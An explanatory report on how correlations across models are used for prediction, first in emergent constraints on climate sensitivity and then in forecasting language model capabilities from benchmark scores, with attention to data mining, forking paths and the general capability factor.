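### Deriving the relation first

*Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018) defends the approach behind Ψ, the measure of temperature variability that Cox and colleagues used to predict ECS. The researcher starts with a climate model simple enough to solve with algebra, derives a relation between an observable quantity and future warming, and tests that relation on the full climate models. The theory supplies the predictor, the sign of the correlation and the shape of the line, so the researcher has much less left to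 search over.

Critics had objected that the simple model behind Ψ, a single store of heat, was too crude. Williamson and colleagues therefore added a second store for the deep ocean and derived the relation again:

ECS = √2 × Q / (σ_Q × a) × Ψ

Q is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, σ_Q is the strength of the random disturbances from weather, and a is the share of the warming that arrives within a few years. With a single store, a equals 1. ECS is proportional to Ψ across models only if Q/(σ_Q × a) is about the same in all of them. In the CMIP5 models, a varies by only about 13%, so the relationship is still approximately linear. The same is true for a third model, in which heat diffuses steadily down into the ocean. The proportionality does not hold in general in either case.

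They did these calculations after the correlation was known, so the result is not an advance prediction. It is still useful evidence, because algebra leaves less room for choice than searching an archive of climate data does.

### What the theory left open

The equations describe a climate disturbed only by random weather. Real temperature records also contain a warming trend, and the theory includes no method for removing it. Because Cox and colleagues chose their 55-year window partly for its agreement with the theory, the close match between the fitted and theoretical slopes is weaker evidence than it appears.

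In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues tried a wider range of window lengths than Cox and colleagues had. Their best estimate of ECS was 3.4 K with 5-year windows, 2.5 K with 25-year windows and 2.9 K with 75-year windows. The 5-year window is not a fair test, because the fast part of the climate's response takes about four years. The 25-year window is harder to dismiss, because it meets the criterion that Williamson and colleagues used in 2024 to defend the 55-year window, which is that the window should lie between the fast response and a slow one of about 200 years.

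The choice of period matters more. When Rypdal and colleagues left out the last 40 years of data, the estimate became 3.2 K with a standard deviation of 0.7 K. The models without any constraint average 3.3 K with the same standard deviation, so Ψ added almost no information. *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* reports a similar result for data that end in 1962, with a central estimate of 3.3 K and a 95% range of 1.9 to 4.7 K.

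Both groups blame the response to outside influences that the windows leave in the data. Williamson and colleagues (2024) report that Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018) do the same in *Assumptions for emergent constraints*, and that better methods of removing this response slightly weaken the correlation.

Cox and colleagues also chose which models to include, using one from each modelling centre to avoid counting similar models twice. Where a centre had several, they took the one closest to the observed temperatures. *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* reports that adding six more models from their list lowers r² from 0.59 to 0.42. If all 22 models are independent, the p-value is still about 0.001, so the choice of models made the relation look stronger but did not create it.

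Williamson and colleagues found that the correlation between Ψ and ECS fell from 0.66 across 15 CMIP5 models to 0.31 across 33 models in the next round, CMIP6. Because the constraint came from a theory, they could check which assumption had failed. The theory assumes that σ_Q, the strength of the weather disturbances, is unrelated to ECS. The correlation between the two was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6. The more sensitive CMIP6 models had weaker disturbances, which lowered their Ψ and hid the relation between Ψ and ECS.

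When they included σ_Q in the predictor, the relation returned in both rounds, but part of the recovered correlation is built in. Their formula for σ_Q contains λ, the extra heat a model sheds per degree of warming, and λ also determines ECS. They could not produce a new estimate for the Earth, because σ_Q is too uncertain in the real climate.

An ordinary t test was therefore not enough, even for a predictor derived from theory. It gave good evidence that the CMIP5 correlation was not due to chance, but it could not test the assumption that later failed.

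### Explanations that come afterwards

Scientists have even more freedom when they write an explanation to fit a known result than when they state a theory in advance. Because the climate system is so tightly coupled, Nowack and Watson-Parris expect that scientists will be able to explain, at least partly, many of the relations a long search finds. But a real mechanism may be far too weak to account for the correlation. They warn that picking the best-performing constraints leads to overfitting even when each has a plausible mechanism.

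The 2017 evaluation includes two cases in which physical plausibility was a poor guide to whether a correlation would persist in CMIP5. Trenberth and Fasullo had proposed that models with too little cloud over the Southern Ocean today can gain more cloud there as the planet warms, and so warm less. The idea is reasonable, but the correlation was negligible in CMIP5. Later work by Grise and others traced the original CMIP3 correlation as much to subtropical clouds as to the Southern Ocean. Caldwell and colleagues called the reasoning behind a 2008 constraint based on the contrast in cloudiness between latitudes "dubious", yet that correlation persisted in CMIP5.

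Some explanations were too vague to test. For five of the 19 constraints, Caldwell and colleagues could not even predict whether the correlation should be positive or negative.

A more demanding approach is to derive a further prediction from the explanation and test it. Caldwell and colleagues split the differences in ECS between models into parts caused by separate processes, such as melting snow or changes in the sunlight that clouds reflect. If T_j is the part caused by process j, and σ is a standard deviation across models, then

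corr(x, ECS) = sum over j of [σ(T_j) / σ(ECS)] × corr(x, T_j)

This equation divides a predictor's correlation with ECS among the processes. If a predictor is supposed to work through low clouds, most of its correlation should come from the term for reflected sunlight.

Four of the 19 constraints passed all the checks. Six did not seem credible, because their correlation came from the wrong process or vanished in other models. Three were ambiguous, including Ψ, whose theory does not involve any particular process. The other six had no explanation clear enough to test.

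This check is easier to pass than it might seem, because clouds cause most of the disagreement about ECS, so even an accidental correlation with ECS will usually come mainly through clouds. All four of the successful constraints involve tropical low clouds. Maps of where each correlation originates are a stricter test, and they only partly fit the explanation for two of the four constraints. One of these two uses measurements of rising air over the tropical Atlantic and East Pacific, but clouds over the West Pacific contributed even more to its correlation.

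### The dispute in terms of odds

The disagreement about physical reasons becomes clearer as a calculation. Let the prior odds be the odds that a predictor is real before anyone tests it. If it passes a significance test, then

posterior odds = prior odds × power / threshold

The power is the probability that a real predictor passes the test, and the threshold is the probability that a worthless one does. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, passing multiplies the odds that a predictor is real by 16. If a good theory makes the prior odds even, they become 16 to 1 in favour. If the predictor comes from a blind search in which about one candidate in a thousand is real, odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 60. These prior odds are illustrative, but they show how two people can reasonably disagree about the same p-value.

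The number of tests does not appear in the formula, but a large search still matters because most of its candidates are poor, which lowers the prior odds for each. Whether the theory or the correlation came first therefore makes no difference in principle, but it matters a great deal in practice, because someone who has already seen a strong correlation will find it hard to judge how plausible the predictor would have seemed beforehand.

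The value of a physical explanation found after a correlation depends on how often people can also explain accidental correlations. Suppose climate scientists could find a plausible mechanism for 90% of real relations and 60% of accidental ones. Finding a mechanism would then multiply the odds that a relation is real by only 1.5, so odds of 1 to 60 would become 1 to 40. To measure the percentage for accidental relations, researchers could secretly reverse the signs of correlations and ask colleagues to explain them.

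Forking paths affect the calculation by raising the true false positive rate above the nominal threshold. If a team's unrecorded choices raise that rate from 5% to 30%, a significant result multiplies the odds that the theory is true by at most 3.3, the value with perfect power. A good theory that started at even odds would then reach only about 3 to 1.

Selective publication hides the failures, which does not change the odds for a predictor that passed a single honest test. But it removes the best evidence about the prior odds, which is how often physical ideas of this kind turn out to be right. If 100 such tests produced 42 successes, about half of the 100 ideas would be real. If they produced six, about five of the six would be accidents. Readers who see only the successes cannot tell which case they are in.

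A very strong correlation can overcome poor prior odds if the models are independent. With 28 independent models, an unrelated predictor's correlation exceeds 0.7 once in 29,600 tries, while a predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 exceeds it about 6% of the time. Passing that threshold therefore multiplies the odds that the predictor is real by roughly 1,800, which turns 1 to 1,000 into nearly 2 to 1 in favour. If the 28 models are equivalent to only 14 independent ones, it multiplies the odds by about 30, to about 1 to 34. Much of the case against mined correlations therefore depends on how closely the models are related.

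### Three policies for a mined correlation

Caldwell and colleagues treat a correlation from a search as a lead, and they add that any constraint should also hold in other collections of models. They suggest looking for constraints on individual processes, which are easier to explain than ECS. But they acknowledged in 2017 that such a constraint is of little practical use if the process has little effect on ECS.

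In their 2020 review, Williamson and colleagues are more hopeful about searching. Distant parts of the climate influence one another, as El Niño influences weather across the tropics, and researchers might never guess some of these links by intuition alone. The review recommends searching for them and then looking for the process responsible, a step that Hall and others called confirmation in 2019. Finding the process could take many years, especially if modelling centres have to save extra output, such as how much heat or moisture moves between two regions. Until then, the relation remains what Caldwell and colleagues call a "potential constraint".

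Williamson and Sansom are the strictest, since they would not use a data-mined correlation to estimate ECS at all, even with a low confidence setting. At 50% confidence, the lowest level they tabulate, their method of widening intervals still gives the slope a 75% probability of having the right sign in the real world, which is too high for an accidental correlation. For Ψ, the same setting also produces a 95% interval for ECS of −0.45 to 5.97 K, and a negative ECS would mean that carbon dioxide cools the planet.

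These policies conflict less than they appear to. A correlation with odds of 1 to 60 can be worth investigating and still be useless for estimating ECS, and Williamson and Sansom object only to using it in the estimate. At those odds, modelling centres would have to save extra output for about 60 correlations to confirm one, so it makes sense to check first whether each correlation holds in another existing round of models.

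## Predicting language model capabilities from benchmark scores

Researchers also fit lines across language models to forecast their capabilities, but the best-known method involves very little searching for predictors. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compressed scores on seven or eight standard benchmarks into three numbers per model, predicted each target from those numbers, and tested their published equations on 20 models released afterwards. Some later work searches much more widely. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, picked the best five predictors out of 133 benchmarks and measured their accuracy on the same data used to pick them.

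### Cheap benchmarks and costly ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects, GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs. These are fairly cheap to run. Agent benchmarks cost more because the model has to use tools over many steps, for example to find and fix a bug in real software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a set of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and that the developers of the recent model Qwen3.5 reported results on 40 language benchmarks at its release.

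A cheap benchmark that predicts scores on an expensive one would save money. Forecasters also want to predict the capabilities of models that don't exist yet, so that developers and governments can prepare for dangerous ones. Prediction is hardest for capabilities that researchers call emergent, where small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Developers usually release only three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to distinguish a real jump from a steep but smooth curve.

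### The observational scaling law

An ordinary scaling law relates error to training computation within one model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. It doesn't carry over to other families, because some developers get much more capability out of the same computation. Ruan and colleagues assumed that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. Their method has three equations.

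The first combines a model's scores on up to eight benchmarks, B₁ to B₈, into a component S:

S = γ₁B₁ + γ₂B₂ + … + γ₈B₈

Principal component analysis sets the weights γ so that the first component accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Caldwell and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to turn related climate models into unrelated meta-models, but here it combines benchmarks. The first component, a measure of general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

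The second equation predicts the target from three components:

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Y is the share of target tasks that the model gets right, and the left side is the logarithm of its odds of success. This keeps predictions between 0 and 1 and gives an S-shaped curve, so an apparent jump in capability may just be the steep middle of the curve. (The full version has one more parameter for tasks where even a poor model scores above zero, but it rarely made a difference.)

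The third equation relates each component to training computation C within a family f:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

For the first component, this line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family. Predicting one benchmark from others doesn't require this equation, so the method also works for models like GPT-4 whose training computation is secret.

One of the published equations predicts GSM8K scores when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the predictors for this task. In terms of the other seven benchmarks, the log-odds are

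−4.77 + 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval

For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, this comes to −1.64, for a predicted score of 16%. For the largest, with 70 billion, it comes to 0.42, for a predicted score of 60%. The equation has seven weights, but the fit determined only four numbers, the constant and one weight for each of the three components.

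The weights are a poor guide to which skills a task needs. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34.27, on XWinograd, a test of multilingual ability. Scoring ten percentage points higher on XWinograd would multiply a model's predicted odds of subtracting correctly by about 31. Ruan and colleagues interpret the large weights on HumanEval in their agent equations as a sign that programming skill matters for agents. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the fit, and the subtraction equation shows that a large weight can fall on a seemingly unrelated benchmark.

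### Tests on stronger and newer models

Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. They fitted the equations to the 47 models that used no more training computation than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the performance of the 30 that used more. This is harder than leaving out models at random, because the equations have to extrapolate to stronger models.

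The main targets were four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The components predicted the stronger models' performance much more accurately than training computation did. They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help on GSM8K.

According to the paper's list of models, the 47 weaker models used to fit the equations come from 15 families, and 17 of the 30 stronger models have a smaller model from the same family among them. The test therefore partly measures whether large models resemble smaller ones from the same family.

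In a stricter, preregistered test, Ruan and colleagues published 11 fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to check their predictions on future models four months later. They then had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, far larger than any Llama 2 model. The predictions for the four emergent tasks were accurate. Those for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting were somewhat off, but still better than predictions based on training computation.

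A search over the old models can't explain this success, because the equations were public before the new models came out. But four months is a short time, and several of the new models, such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2, were successors to ones already in the data, much as the CMIP5 models were modified versions of earlier climate models. All 20 new models were base models, so the test didn't cover the two agent equations.

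The evidence on agents is much weaker. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but one or two points are too few to show whether a curve has the right shape. When they later held out 20% of the models on the first benchmark, the curve followed the general trend but somewhat underestimated the stronger models.

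### How much searching went into the law

The paper discloses unusually many of its choices, so readers can list most of them and judge which could have made the results look better.

| Choice | How they made it | Likely effect on the reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight benchmarks | Standard tests, with seven or eight of them used for each target | Little |
| Three components | Compared one to four; three predicted best in most experiments | Slightly flattering |
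| Method of filling in missing scores | Most robust in preliminary experiments | Very small, since under 1% of scores were missing |
| Fewer training models for arithmetic tasks | The usual cutoff left too many models with near-perfect scores | Made the test harder |
| No GSM8K as a predictor of arithmetic | It may already include the same skills | Made the test harder |
| Separate cutoffs for three newer benchmarks | Too few weak models scored above chance | Unclear |

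The number of components is the clearest case of picking what worked best, since the comparison used errors on the held-out models. But there were only four options, and the equations published in May 2024 already used three components, so this choice can't have made the results on the 20 newer models look better than they are.

The results on the three newer benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, deserve more caution. These benchmarks belong to a harder set of six. Ruan and colleagues left out two because existing models did too poorly on them, and one because it was too easy to predict. They fitted new equations for the remaining three, so these tests were not preregistered.

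Compressing the eight benchmarks into three principal components removes most of the opportunity for screening, because principal component analysis doesn't use the target and so can't select benchmarks that happen to correlate with it. A researcher choosing among the benchmarks directly could try 255 combinations for each target. In an ordinary linear regression on 47 independent models, three components unrelated to the target would account for about 6.5% of its variation on average, or 21% if each of the 15 families counted as a single model. The best of 41,741 unrelated candidates, tried one at a time on 47 independent models, would typically account for about a third.

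Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that components compressed from benchmark scores fit the chosen benchmarks too closely, because the method does not account for measurement error, and that the main component mostly stands in for model size. In Kearns's alternative, model size influences capabilities, which produce the scores with some error. This alternative predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also infers underlying capabilities from the scores, but lets the relation differ between model families.

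### Forecasting later models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best score any model will reach by a given date. They ordered 38 models by release date, divided them into four groups, and used earlier groups to predict later groups' scores on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard.

The first test compared how well four measures predict a benchmark score when the measure's value is already known. The first principal component, recalculated each time without the target benchmark, had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. Elo, a rating based on people's preferences between two models' answers, had an error of 8.0 points. The error was 10.2 points for training computation and 14.6 points for release date alone.

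A real forecast also has to predict the measure itself. The most accurate of the six methods predicted the first component from the release date and the benchmark score from the component, with an error of 8.2 points for the leading models. Using Elo in place of the component gave an error of 9.5 points, and the worst method gave 19.7. Choosing the method with the lowest of six errors makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, especially since so few models ever lead the field that the errors are noisy. But Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their own forecasts, because it was available for nearly all the leading models.

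Those forecasts were for agent benchmarks, and they were very uncertain. The best guess for reaching 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best guess for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, was December 2026, with an interval of nearly eight years. That forecast used scores from only eight models. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the method itself stops working. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might improve faster than the earlier trend.

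Another safeguard, as with families of climate models, is to hold out all of one developer's models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this with 34 models from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026. For each company, it fits a line to the other companies' models and uses that line to predict the company's scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from its scores on software engineering.

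Extrapolating to stronger models remains difficult. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied the related problem of predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. All of the methods depended on the new model resembling those used to fit them, and accuracy fell markedly for stronger models. A simple regression on a random sample of questions beat most of the methods that chose questions carefully.

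### Tasks that do not follow a smooth curve

A forecaster could also predict a model's performance on a task from its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this relation. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse or jumped suddenly.

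This count is useful because it includes the failures, which are missing from the published record of constraints on ECS. A forecaster who picks a similar task without looking at the data can start by assuming a roughly 40% chance that it will follow a simple curve.

The analysis also found forking paths in the choice of text collection on which to measure the loss, a choice researchers must make to compare models trained on different data. On one question-answering task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data looked better. On another, models trained on two collections followed the same curve with one choice and clearly different curves with the other.

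The 39% depends on which models are studied. One task, BoolQ, showed no trend in one set of models only because their losses covered too narrow a range, and a trend appeared in a set with a wider range. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports much more regular results from 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training text to model size, a simple power law in training computation described accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks. Forecasting is therefore much easier for someone who can control how the models are trained than for someone who has to use models that developers have already released. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that loss tracks capability closely when the training data stay the same, but that attempts to predict performance on individual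 tasks have had mixed results.

More flexible curves can also improve predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a language model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual pieces of text. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

### Choosing among many benchmarks

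Model developers openly screen benchmarks, because they train small models to decide which data to use for a large one and need tests that give useful results at small scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) selected measures with a high ratio of signal to noise and dropped benchmarks that were too noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) provides some support for this approach. It compared models trained on 25 different datasets and measured how often a benchmark ranked the datasets the same way for small models as for a larger one. Across benchmarks, this rate of agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of signal to noise, but no such relation with signal or noise alone. The paper therefore tried at least three measures, but choosing the best of so few would not explain such a strong correlation unless there were very few benchmarks.

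Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a much larger search. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible pairs. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores by assuming that the model's average, the benchmark's average and two other numbers per model explain most of the scores. They compared 84 versions of the method by hiding half of each model's scores. The chosen version had a median error of 4.6 points. Several others came within a tenth of a point of it, so choosing among the 84 can't have made the error look much smaller than it was.

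They then looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. There are about 321 million possible sets of five, but they tried only 655 by using a greedy search, which picks the best single benchmark, then the best one to add to it, and so on. The search selected GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points.

That figure is too optimistic for new models, because the same scores were used to pick the five benchmarks and to measure the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this and recommend repeating the search whenever the data change. The figure also counts the five benchmarks themselves as predicted with zero error, which would lower the median even if they had not been chosen by a search.

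Their test on later models avoids the screening problem. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few randomly chosen scores of the new model, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Some of this improvement again comes from counting revealed scores as perfect predictions. For a model with 31 scores, the average in the collection, revealing ten makes the median of all 31 errors equal to the sixth smallest of the 21 real prediction errors, when it should be the eleventh smallest. The result for one revealed score is hardly affected.

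Zeng and Papailiopoulos corrected for multiple comparisons in another part of the paper. They tested 16 factors that might make a score easier to predict, using two measures of error, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 32 results at a 1% false discovery rate. Eight factors remained significant on both measures. For example, predictions were better when the data included recent models and benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target. They did not correct for the search for the best five benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues, Pimpale and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues don't formally correct for the number of options they tried, though Ruan and colleagues had the least need to because they tested fixed equations on new models.

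Researchers could test the greedy search in a similar way. For each new model, they would choose the five benchmarks using only models released earlier, then measure the error on the new model's other scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) comes close to this design. It reveals between one and 15 selected scores of each held-out model and measures the error only on that model's remaining scores, so the revealed scores can't lower the error.

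## Why a high correlation between two benchmarks shows little

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores.) The median was only slightly higher for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for pairs in different categories (0.68).

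The standard test of a correlation is of little use here because its null hypothesis, a true correlation of zero, is false for nearly every pair of benchmarks. Suppose that 50 benchmarks each have a true correlation of 0.81 with a target only because they and the target all reflect how capable a model is in general. With 21 independent models, a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests requires a correlation of 0.67, and about 46 of the 50 benchmarks would pass.

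A search of climate models goes wrong when it finds a predictor unrelated to the target. A search of benchmarks is more likely to find one that does predict the target, but only because it reflects general capability, as the other benchmarks do. The mistake is to think that this benchmark has special predictive power. Testing it on new models may not reveal the mistake, because the benchmark will keep predicting the target as long as models improve at everything together. It fails when a developer improves one skill alone. If a set of chess puzzles happened to correlate best with skill at finding security flaws, a forecaster who relied on it would raise a false alarm about a model that had only improved at chess.

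### The general capability factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The share is usually higher for language models.

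The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In the same year, Ilić attributed 85% of the variation on two leaderboards to a single factor. These results are partly compatible, because comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51, so a general ability could underlie all three.

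Later work mostly supports one dominant factor. This work includes Ilić and Gignac's larger study *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
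| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are included. The general factor looks larger when the models range from very weak to very strong, and smaller when the tests are more varied. *ADELE technical blog* likewise attributes the disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few abilities.

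Model size accounts for part of the dominant factor. Across the 19 reasoning tasks that Kearns studied, the average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicts. Kearns calls the factor an illusion because it splits up in a statistical model that includes size as a cause of capability. The two largest factors in that model explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But a version that left size out and only replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from the curves rather than from including size.

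There is also only weak evidence that this alternative predicts better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. The alternative had smaller errors on 12 of 19 held-out tasks, but 19 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 36% of the time.

None of these studies can show why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but in the contingent world a correlation lasts only as long as developers keep paying to improve both skills.

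### Removing general capability

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. To calculate it for a candidate benchmark x, a target y and general capability g, a researcher predicts x from g with a straight line and keeps each model's error, does the same for y, and correlates the two sets of errors. A formula gives the same answer directly:

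partial r = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose benchmark x and the target have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.9 each with the general factor g. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. The partial correlation is therefore (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.21. Adding x to a forecast that already uses g would reduce the squared error by 0.21², or about 4%. Someone who looked only at the 0.85 would think that x explained 72% of the variation in the target.

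The partial correlation is reliable only if general capability is measured accurately. Suppose x and y are related only through g, so that their correlation is 0.81, but the researcher's measure of g has a correlation of only 0.9 with g itself. Both benchmarks will then have a correlation of 0.81 with the measured factor, and the formula will give a partial correlation of 0.45, all of it due to general capability that the imperfect measure did not remove.

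A different problem arises when x and y helped to define the factor. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A high value on one benchmark must therefore be offset by low values on others, which alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The negative correlations need not be a sign of competing specialised skills beneath the general factor, as Krakauer takes them to be.

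The pairs that stayed positive, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond both require long reasoning. Researchers can avoid the arithmetic problem by calculating the factor without the candidate or the target.

### How much chance leaves behind

Screening candidates for the highest partial correlation brings back the multiple comparisons problem. The calculation is the same as for ordinary correlations, except that removing g uses up one data point. If each of the 21 families in the data of Ruan and colleagues counts as one independent model, the best of 50 candidates with no connection to the target beyond g typically has a partial correlation of about 0.52. If all 77 models were independent, it would be about 0.27.

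The 0.52 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.52, or about 0.91. A researcher would see one benchmark at 0.91 and most of the others near 0.81, and could easily conclude that the first measures something close to the target. A search of this size would produce a correlation higher than the 0.85 in the earlier example by chance alone.

A benchmark chosen in advance needs a partial correlation of 0.44 across 21 families to be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates raises that threshold to 0.68, and a benchmark with a true partial correlation of 0.5 would reach it only about one time in seven.

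### Scores that rise over time

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 72% of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond and 47% on GSM8K. Even if the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, those trends would give them a correlation of about 0.58.

Epoch AI gives an example of how the correlation between benchmarks depends on which models are included. METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ much more from those of other benchmarks. A search that ranks candidate benchmarks by correlation will favour those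 with results for old models.

Removing the trend weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. After Krakauer subtracted a straight line in time from each of the five benchmarks, the first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. These figures imply that the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. Progress comes in jumps, which a straight line fits poorly, so some shared trend probably remains.

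Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure comes from just four models. With random numbers for four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain around 60% of the variation, so this drop is very weak evidence of a change.

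### Families that count many times

The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 entries but only 64 architectures, and many entries were slightly modified copies of others. The weakest correlation between any two tasks was 0.11. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong less than once in a trillion tries with 4,395 independent models, but about 39% of the time with 64. Architectures are only a rough stand-in for independent families, but a p-value means little if its calculation treats every copy as an independent model. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard to 591, largely to remove redundant ones.

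Families can also create a partial correlation, because a developer's priorities affect several benchmarks at once. After general capability, the next component that Epoch AI found in its data was higher for models that were good at acting as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but newer models show a similar pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on a combined index of capability, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

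The Agent Company, which tests office work, and OSWorld, which tests computer use, both had large weights on this component. Scores on one might still predict scores on the other after controlling for general capability. That could be because the two need a common skill, or because Anthropic worked to improve its models on both. Data from ten versions of Claude can't settle this, since they all reflect the same company's choices. Recalculating the correlation without Anthropic's models would be a better check.

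### Benchmarks that stop distinguishing models

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The version revised in June 2026 has 43 problems, two of them public (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In September, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that AI had now solved every problem at least once and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

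Tier 4 can still separate the models below the leader. The other four in OpenAI's table scored between 73.2% and 87.8%. For a cross-model regression, the spread of scores matters more than the record score, and scores on GPQA Diamond are much closer together. Six models in the same announcement scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. With 198 questions, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so luck could explain much of the difference between these models.

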